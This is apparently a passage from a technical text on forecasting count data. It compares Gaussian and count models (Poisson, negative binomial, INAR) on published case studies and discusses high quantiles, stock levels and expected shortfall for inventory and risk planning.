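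The Gaussian model's poor performance at the end of the series probably comes from its transformation. The forecaster estimates one Box-Cox power for all 34 years, so the years with more cases largely determine it. The transformation is therefore least suitable for the low-count months, which matter most as a country approaches elimination. The negative binomial model suits both periods better because its variance approaches the mean as cases disappear.

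### Road casualties in Britain

Quddus (2007), in *Time Series Count Data Models*, compared Gaussian and count models on two series. One was yearly road deaths in Great Britain from 1950 to 2005, which averaged 5,769. The other was monthly car casualties in central London's congestion charging zone from 1991 to 2005, which averaged 61.

A Gaussian ARIMA model of the logarithm of yearly deaths gave the best forecasts, with an error of 2.8% for 2001 to 2005. A Poisson INAR model had an error of 6.0%, and negative binomial regressions that did not depend on past counts had errors above 23%. On the years used for fitting, the INAR model was almost as accurate as ARIMA, with a root mean squared error of 318 deaths, compared with 309 for ARIMA.

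For the London casualties, the order was reversed. The published errors for the first ten months of 2005 are 0.91% for INAR, 1.05% for negative binomial regression and 1.36% for SARIMA. These cannot be average percentage errors, because even a forecaster who knew that a Poisson count had a mean of 45 would expect to miss by 12%. Quddus's formula sums the errors instead of averaging them, so the figures are probably sums of ten proportions, which would make the averages about 9%, 11% and 14%.

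Quddus concludes that preserving whole numbers matters when counts are low. The London series is weak evidence for this, because a Poisson distribution with a mean of 61 is close to normal. Differences in the models' mean equations better explain the results. The SARIMA model differenced the series both monthly and yearly even though its seasonality was fairly weak, which adds noise that the moving-average terms have to remove. The INAR model had no seasonal terms and used last month's casualties, the introduction of the charge and the number of accidents across London in the same month. The other models also used the London-wide accident count, although a forecaster would not know it in advance.

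The study compared only point forecasts. Its negative binomial estimates imply a variance about 1.7 times the mean for the London casualties, so a Poisson INAR model would probably have given prediction intervals that were too narrow, even though its point forecasts were good.

### Daily calls to three call centres

A continuous distribution can describe counts of thousands of events a day, so the main question is how the variance changes. In *Statistical and Economic Evaluation of Time Series Models for Forecasting Arrivals*, Bastianin, Galeotti and Manera (2018) forecast daily calls to an Israeli bank, an Italian energy company and an American bank, which received on average about 1,000, 31,000 and 45,000 calls a day. They compared Poisson and negative binomial regressions with Gaussian models of the logarithm of the counts, some of which included a GARCH equation that lets the variance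 change from day to day.

The table shows one-day forecast errors for the Italian company, as a percentage of the error from repeating the figure for the same day last week.

| Model | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Gaussian, log calls, seasonal terms and GARCH | 56.9% |
| Gaussian, log calls, seasonal terms, constant variance | 57.1% |
| Gaussian, log calls, two previous days | 59.0% |
| Negative binomial | 76.1% |
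| Poisson | 76.4% |

The Gaussian models clearly gave better point forecasts, but they also had better mean equations. The two count models used only the day of the week and the previous day's calls. They appear to have put the raw number of calls inside an exponential, as the Toscana virus regressions did. The third Gaussian model also used only recent days and the day of the week, but it took logarithms of past calls and let their effects differ by weekday.

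A regression with the same predictors and an exponential distribution, which is continuous, had the same published error as the negative binomial. Modeling the data as whole numbers therefore made no difference to the point forecast at this volume. Letting the variance change also made little difference, lowering the error from 57.1% to 56.9% in one pair of models and raising it from 58.4% to 58.5% in another. Bastianin and colleagues put more weight on the variance equation because it improved a model's ranking in most of their comparisons, including those for longer horizons.

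The variance matters much more for intervals. The percentages reported for the Israeli bank's 92 test days make sense only as the coverage of central intervals.

| Model | Inside 75% interval | Inside 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 13% | 26% |
| Negative binomial | 95% | 100% |
| Gaussian, log calls, GARCH | 88% | 98% |
| Gaussian, log calls, seasonal terms and GARCH | 89% | 96% |

The Poisson intervals were so narrow that they were almost useless, because a Poisson model with a mean of 1,000 calls a day has a standard deviation of only 32. The negative binomial intervals were too wide, especially at the 75% level. The Gaussian models with changing variance came closest to the right width, although their 75% intervals were also too wide.

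At this volume, a negative binomial and a Gaussian model of logarithms both assume that the standard deviation is almost proportional to the mean. The negative binomial's intervals are probably wider because its mean equation is simpler and leaves more variation for α to absorb. The negative binomial distribution would suit these calls about as well as the lognormal if its model had the same lags and a dispersion that could change over time.

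## High quantiles and stock for slow-moving goods

Suppose a shop sells an average of two units of a spare part a month. It orders monthly, and the supplier takes two months to deliver. An order placed today arrives in two months and the next one a month later, so the units in the shop and on order must last three months. Expected demand over that time is six units. If the shop stocked six and demand were negative binomial with a variance of twice the mean, demand would exceed the stock 39% of the time.

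The shop therefore needs a higher order-up-to level, which is the total of stock and outstanding orders that it restores each time it orders. The best level depends on costs. One more unit costs the shop cₒ if nobody needs it and saves cᵤ if somebody does. As with the quantile loss, adding units lowers the expected cost until the level reaches the smallest Q for which

P(demand ≤ Q) ≥ cᵤ / (cᵤ + cₒ)

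The right-hand side is 95% if a missing unit costs 19 times as much as a surplus one, and 99% if it costs 99 times as much.

Many firms choose the probability that stock will cover demand directly, because they cannot estimate the cost of losing a customer. *Distributional regression for demand forecasting in e-grocery* (Ulrich, Jahnke and colleagues, 2018) describes a German online grocer that aims for 97% to 99%, since customers who find an item out of stock may cancel the whole order. A target of 97% implies that a missing unit costs about 32 times as much as a surplus one.

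### One order-up-to level under three distributions

If the spare part's monthly demand has a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, α is 0.5. This variance-to-mean ratio of 2 is realistic, since the ratio averaged 1.9 in the car parts that Snyder and colleagues studied. If months are independent, demand over three months has a mean of 6 and a variance of 12. It is also negative binomial, because the monthly size parameters add up, from 2 for one month to 6 for three.

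The table gives the order-up-to levels, with the Gaussian ones rounded up to whole units.

| Distribution of three-month demand | Variance | 95% level | 99% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 6 | 10 | 12 |
| Gaussian, variance equal to the mean | 6 | 11 | 12 |
| Gaussian, correct variance | 12 | 12 | 15 |
| Negative binomial | 12 | 12 | 16 |

If demand is negative binomial, the Poisson 99% level of 12 is enough in only 95.2% of three-month periods, so the shop would run short almost five times as often as planned. The Gaussian with the correct variance gives the right 95% level, but its 99% level is one unit too low and covers 98.7% of periods. Lengu, Syntetos and Babai (2014) consider the normal distribution invalid for spare parts because both the number of orders and their size vary. In this example, however, the wrong variance lowers the 99% level by three or four units, while the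 wrong shape lowers it by only one.

The quantile has to be for total demand over three months. The 95% quantile for a single month is 6, and tripling it gives 18, which would cover demand in 99.7% of three-month periods. The shop would then hold 50% more stock than it needs, because demand is rarely high in all three months.

High counts occur in consecutive months if their cause lasts, as in the earlier example of US deaths. If the rate deviates from its forecast by the same proportion in all three months, each month still has a variance of 4, but the total has a variance of 24, and the order-up-to levels rise to 16 and 22.

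Some planners set a target for the fill rate, the share of demand met straight from stock. Snyder and colleagues show how to find the stock level that meets such a target by simulation, for a part with Poisson demand and a current mean of 0.75 a month. The mean changes by exponential smoothing with a weight of 0.1, delivery takes two months, and the target is a fill rate of 90% in the third month. They start with a level of 2.25, the expected demand over three months. In one simulated future, demand over the three months is 0, 2 and 1. This leaves 0.25 units at the start of the third month, so the shop can meet only a quarter of that month's demand. They simulate many futures and raise the level until average sales in the third month reach 90% of average demand.

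Because the smoothing weight is so small, treating the mean as constant gives nearly the same answer without simulation. Four units give a fill rate of about 88% and five give about 96%, so the shop needs five. If demand is negative binomial with a variance of twice the mean, five units give only 85%, so the shop needs six.

### Monthly demand for 1,046 car parts

Snyder and colleagues tested which models describe such demand best. A US car manufacturer supplied 51 months of data for 2,674 slow-moving parts, of which 2,509 had complete records. They kept the 1,046 parts that had sold in at least ten months, with at least one sale in the first 15 months and at least one in the last 15. They fitted each model to 45 months and tested it on the remaining six.

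The table gives improvements over a Poisson model with a constant mean. Each figure is 100 times the difference in the logarithm of the score, which is roughly a percentage. The first three columns are for forecasts one month ahead, and the last is for the six-month total. MASE is the mean absolute scaled error.

| Model | Likelihood | Ranked probability score | MASE | Ranked probability score, six-month total |
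|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative binomial, constant mean | 14.5 | 13.7 | 0.0 | 11.1 |
| Poisson, damped smoothing | 10.9 | 16.7 | 15.4 | 33.0 |
| Negative binomial, damped smoothing | 20.5 | 25.7 | 15.9 | 41.6 |
| Negative binomial, plain smoothing | 20.1 | 26.9 | 18.9 | 44.2 |
| Zero every month | −∞ | 10.0 | 68.4 | −2.8 |

With a constant mean, the negative binomial beat the Poisson by 14.5% on the likelihood score. Their MASE was identical, as any measure of point accuracy would be, because both models used the average of past demand as the point forecast. With damped smoothing, the negative binomial's gain was 20.5% and the Poisson's was 10.9%, while their MASE was almost the same.

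A likelihood gain of 14.5 means the joint probability of the six observed months was about 16% higher under the negative binomial than under the Poisson. That difference is too small to detect in six months of data for one part, but it is clear when averaged over 1,046 parts.

Forecasting zero every month easily had the best one-month MASE, although a shop that followed that forecast would hold no stock. It fails on the likelihood score because it gives zero probability to every sale. Its advantage on MASE also shrinks over a longer period, because total demand is less often zero and fewer parts have a median of zero. For the six-month total, its MASE was 26.8% better than the constant Poisson's, compared with 31.7% better for plain negative binomial smoothing.

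The last column matters most for stock because it covers demand over several months. Letting the mean change improved the Poisson model by 33.0% in that column, while switching to the negative binomial with a constant mean gained only 11.1%. Errors from an out-of-date level add up over the months, while much of the random variation averages out. A business with long delivery times therefore gains more from a model that follows changes in demand than from the right distribution, although combining the two gave the best results.

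Croston's 1972 method, the standard for slow-moving goods, smooths order sizes and the gaps between orders separately. Snyder and colleagues gave it a complete predictive distribution by assuming that order sizes are one plus a Poisson-distributed number. This version's likelihood gain was 15.8%, below that of either negative binomial smoothing model.

Choosing a model for each part by AIC gave a smaller likelihood gain (18.6%) than using damped negative binomial smoothing on every part (20.5%). AIC selected a constant mean for 60% of parts and split the distributions almost evenly among Poisson (34%), negative binomial (36%) and hurdle-shifted Poisson (30%). With 45 months of data, many of these choices were probably due to chance. The negative binomial can also come close to a Poisson where a Poisson fits better, so using it for every part does little harm.

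The study by Snyder and colleagues has two limits for anyone setting stock levels. They had no data on costs or delivery times, so they scored whole forecast distributions and did not check how often stock set at the 95% or 99% quantile would have met demand. They also left out the slowest-selling parts, and they note that for a part that sells once or twice a year, the decision is often whether to hold one unit or order it when a customer asks.

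### High sales that every model missed

A negative binomial forecast can still set high quantiles too low. Kolassa compared three methods on daily sales from two retailers, and all three, including negative binomial regression, gave too little probability to high sales. Kolassa applied the randomised probability integral transform both to all of a retailer's series together and to each series separately, so a few unusual products are unlikely to explain the result. A shop that stocked to these models' 99% quantile would probably have run out on more than 1% of days.

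The true shortfall may be larger, because a shop cannot sell more than it has in stock. Sales records therefore understate demand on the busiest days, and a model fitted to these records has too short an upper tail. The online grocer avoids this problem because its customers fill their baskets before they learn what is out of stock, so it records what they wanted as well as what they bought.

Ulrich and colleagues used these demand records to forecast a year of daily demand for five fresh products in six warehouses. The products sell quickly. Daily demand for grapes was usually between 100 and 400 packs, and at that level even a modest α makes the variance much larger than the mean. With a target of 97% for grapes, Poisson regression was one of four models that fell up to 17% short, while the other eight came within 6%.

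One of the eight was a Gaussian regression whose variance could change with the predictors. At these volumes, as with the call centres, the Gaussian shape is less of a problem than it is for spare parts. No distribution gave the lowest cost for all five products. The best regressions with a changing variance led to costs up to 25% lower than those from an ordinary linear regression, which assumes a constant variance.

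### Eleven methods on four datasets

In their September 2026 benchmark, Damato and colleagues scored high quantiles directly with the quantile score. They tested each method on two successive periods at the end of every series and divided its losses by the average change between neighbouring periods.

The tables show eight of the eleven methods on two of the four datasets. TWEES is the Tweedie smoothing model described earlier. The two Gaussian ARMA models adapt the mean to intermittent demand. MARWAL also models whether there is any demand, and NNARMA keeps the mean positive. Lower values are better throughout.

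The first dataset has monthly demand for 5,000 Royal Air Force spare parts.

| Method | Squared error (scaled root mean) | 50% quantile | 97.5% quantile | 99.5% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative binomial smoothing | 0.704 | 0.316 | 0.407 | 0.215 |
| TWEES | 0.702 | 0.316 | 0.406 | 0.221 |
| Hurdle-shifted Poisson smoothing | 0.703 | 0.316 | 0.396 | 0.241 |
| Empirical distribution | 0.703 | 0.316 | 0.400 | 0.234 |
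| WSS bootstrap | 0.722 | 0.316 | 0.415 | 0.209 |
| Zhou and Viswanathan bootstrap | 0.741 | 0.317 | 0.492 | 0.364 |
| Gaussian ARMA (MARWAL) | 0.703 | 0.536 | 0.429 | 0.309 |
| Gaussian ARMA (NNARMA) | 0.715 | 0.549 | 0.429 | 0.309 |

The second has daily sales of 280 Walmart products, which sold nothing on about half of all days.

| Method | Squared error (scaled root mean) | 50% quantile | 97.5% quantile | 99.5% quantile |
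|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative binomial smoothing | 0.835 | 0.575 | 0.264 | 0.101 |
| TWEES | 0.830 | 0.570 | 0.239 | 0.084 |
| Hurdle-shifted Poisson smoothing | 0.837 | 0.575 | 0.254 | 0.116 |
| Empirical distribution | 0.899 | 0.631 | 0.276 | 0.078 |
| WSS bootstrap | 0.907 | 0.620 | 0.271 | 0.082 |
| Zhou and Viswanathan bootstrap | 0.904 | 0.605 | 0.235 | 0.071 |
| Gaussian ARMA (MARWAL) | 0.854 | 0.668 | 0.351 | 0.207 |
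| Gaussian ARMA (NNARMA) | 0.844 | 0.653 | 0.338 | 0.200 |

On the Air Force parts, MARWAL practically tied for the lowest squared error, yet its loss at the median was 70% higher than that of the count models. A Gaussian distribution has the same mean and median, so if a part has no demand in nine months out of ten, a Gaussian model with the right mean gives a positive median when the true median is zero. The Gaussian models also had about twice the loss of negative binomial smoothing at the 99.5% quantile on the Walmart sales.

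Part of this gap may come from these particular ARMA models. In another experiment, Damato and colleagues compared TWEES with ordinary Gaussian exponential smoothing on the individual pasta products, which sold on three days out of four. The average loss with Gaussian smoothing was about 21% higher at the median (0.510 versus 0.421), and about 15% higher at both the 97.5% quantile (0.159 versus 0.138) and the 99.5% quantile (0.060 versus 0.052).

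Negative binomial smoothing and TWEES, the most consistent methods overall, also did well at the 99.5% quantile. Across the four datasets, negative binomial smoothing ranked between second and sixth at that quantile, and TWEES between second and fifth. The WSS bootstrap did about as well, ranking between first and sixth, but it ranked ninth or lower on squared error on every dataset. A stock manager who needs only the 99.5% quantile could use the bootstrap, but one who also needs expected sales for a budget would do better with one of the smoothing models.

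The empirical distribution ranked second at the 99.5% quantile on the Walmart sales but last on the automotive series, where its loss was 0.100 compared with 0.045 for negative binomial smoothing. The Walmart histories cover about 1,860 days, with sales above the 99.5% quantile on about nine of them, while the automotive histories cover 18 months at most. The Zhou and Viswanathan bootstrap likewise ranked first on the Walmart sales but tenth on the automotive series.

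The Walmart ranking at the 99.5% quantile is less certain than it looks. The test had 15,680 outcomes (56 days for each of 280 products), and a perfect forecast of that quantile would be too low for only about 78 of them. The negative binomial's loss was 42% above the best, but it stayed in the leading group in a statistical test for equally good methods. The Air Force test had 120,000 outcomes, so its results deserve more weight.

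### The cost of ordering too little blood

Quantile losses do not measure how much money a better model saves. Alwan and Weiß (2017), in *Newsvendor Model in Presence of Correlated Discrete Demand*, calculated the costs for a hospital that needed an average of 2.8 bags of red blood cells a day, with a variance 2.4 times the mean. They assumed that the hospital could not carry surplus bags over to the next day. They set the cost of a missing bag at $80, because it requires an emergency delivery, and that of a surplus bag at $20. The hospital should then order the 80% quantile of demand.

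The best fixed order under the fitted negative binomial was five bags a day, which cost $20,040 over the 240 days of data. Adjusting the order each day with a negative binomial INAR model reduced the cost by 3%, to $19,380. The saving was small because the correlation between consecutive days was only 0.27, so one day's demand explained about 7% of the variance in the next day's.

A Poisson distribution with the same mean gives an order of four bags. If the fitted negative binomial is right, that mistake adds less than a dollar a day, or about 1%, to the hospital's costs. The mistake becomes expensive at a higher quantile. If a missing bag cost $99 and a surplus one $1, the Poisson order would be seven bags and the negative binomial order twelve. Ordering seven would nearly double the expected cost, because demand would exceed seven bags on about 6% of days.

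Alwan and Weiß (2017) found in *INAR implementation of newsvendor model for serially dependent demand counts* that orders based on a Gaussian autoregression can cost more than a fixed order made without a forecasting model, even when demand is correlated from one period to the next. When correlation is as weak as it was at the hospital, modelling it saves little, and an error in the shape of the distribution can easily cost more than the amount saved.

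### The size of the worst outcomes

A 95% quantile does not show how high counts will be in the other 5% of periods. The expected shortfall measures this by averaging all the quantiles above the 95% level, which gives roughly the average count in the highest 5% of periods. *Analysis and Forecasting of Risk in Count Processes* (Homburg, Weiß and colleagues, 2021) reports simulations in which Gaussian models usually underestimated both figures.

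They simulated 1,000 series for each setting, with means from 1 to 10, and fitted both the correct count model and a Gaussian autoregression. The table gives results for series of 250 observations with a correlation of 0.55 between neighbouring counts. The negative binomial series had a variance of 2.4 times the mean.

| Forecast and type of series | Too low, count model | Too low, Gaussian | Average error when too low, count model | Average error when too low, Gaussian |
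|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% quantile, Poisson | 9% | 61% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 95% quantile, negative binomial | 27% | 87% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Expected shortfall, Poisson | 46% | 78% | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Expected shortfall, negative binomial | 56% | 99.8% | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Rounding largely explains why these quantile results differ from the 2019 simulations described earlier, in which Gaussian 95% quantiles were mostly too high. The 2019 study rounded Gaussian quantiles up to whole numbers, while the 2021 study left them as fractions, so a forecast of 4.9 counted as too low when the true quantile was 5. Anyone stocking goods has to round up to whole units anyway, which would remove many of these errors, especially for the Poisson series.

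The expected shortfall allows a fairer comparison because it does not need to be a whole number. For negative binomial series, the Gaussian forecast was almost always too low, by an average of 2.2. With 2,500 observations, the count model's average error when it was too low fell to 0.3, but the Gaussian model's stayed at 2.2 because no normal distribution has a long enough upper tail.

Homburg and colleagues also examined storm surges on the German island of Norderney, which averaged 1.9 a season over 100 seasons. The fitted negative binomial gives a 95% quantile of 5 surges and an expected shortfall of 6.8, compared with 4.9 and 5.6 for the Gaussian. The two quantiles agree after rounding up, but the Gaussian still understates the number of surges in the worst seasons.

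Even when the distribution is right, its estimated parameters are uncertain. To measure this uncertainty, Homburg and colleagues simulated 1,000 new sets of 100 seasons from the fitted negative binomial and refitted the model to each set. In at least 95% of the sets, the estimated 95% quantile was 6 or lower, and the estimated expected shortfall was no more than 8.1. A planner who wants a margin for estimation error would therefore prepare for six surges a season instead of five.
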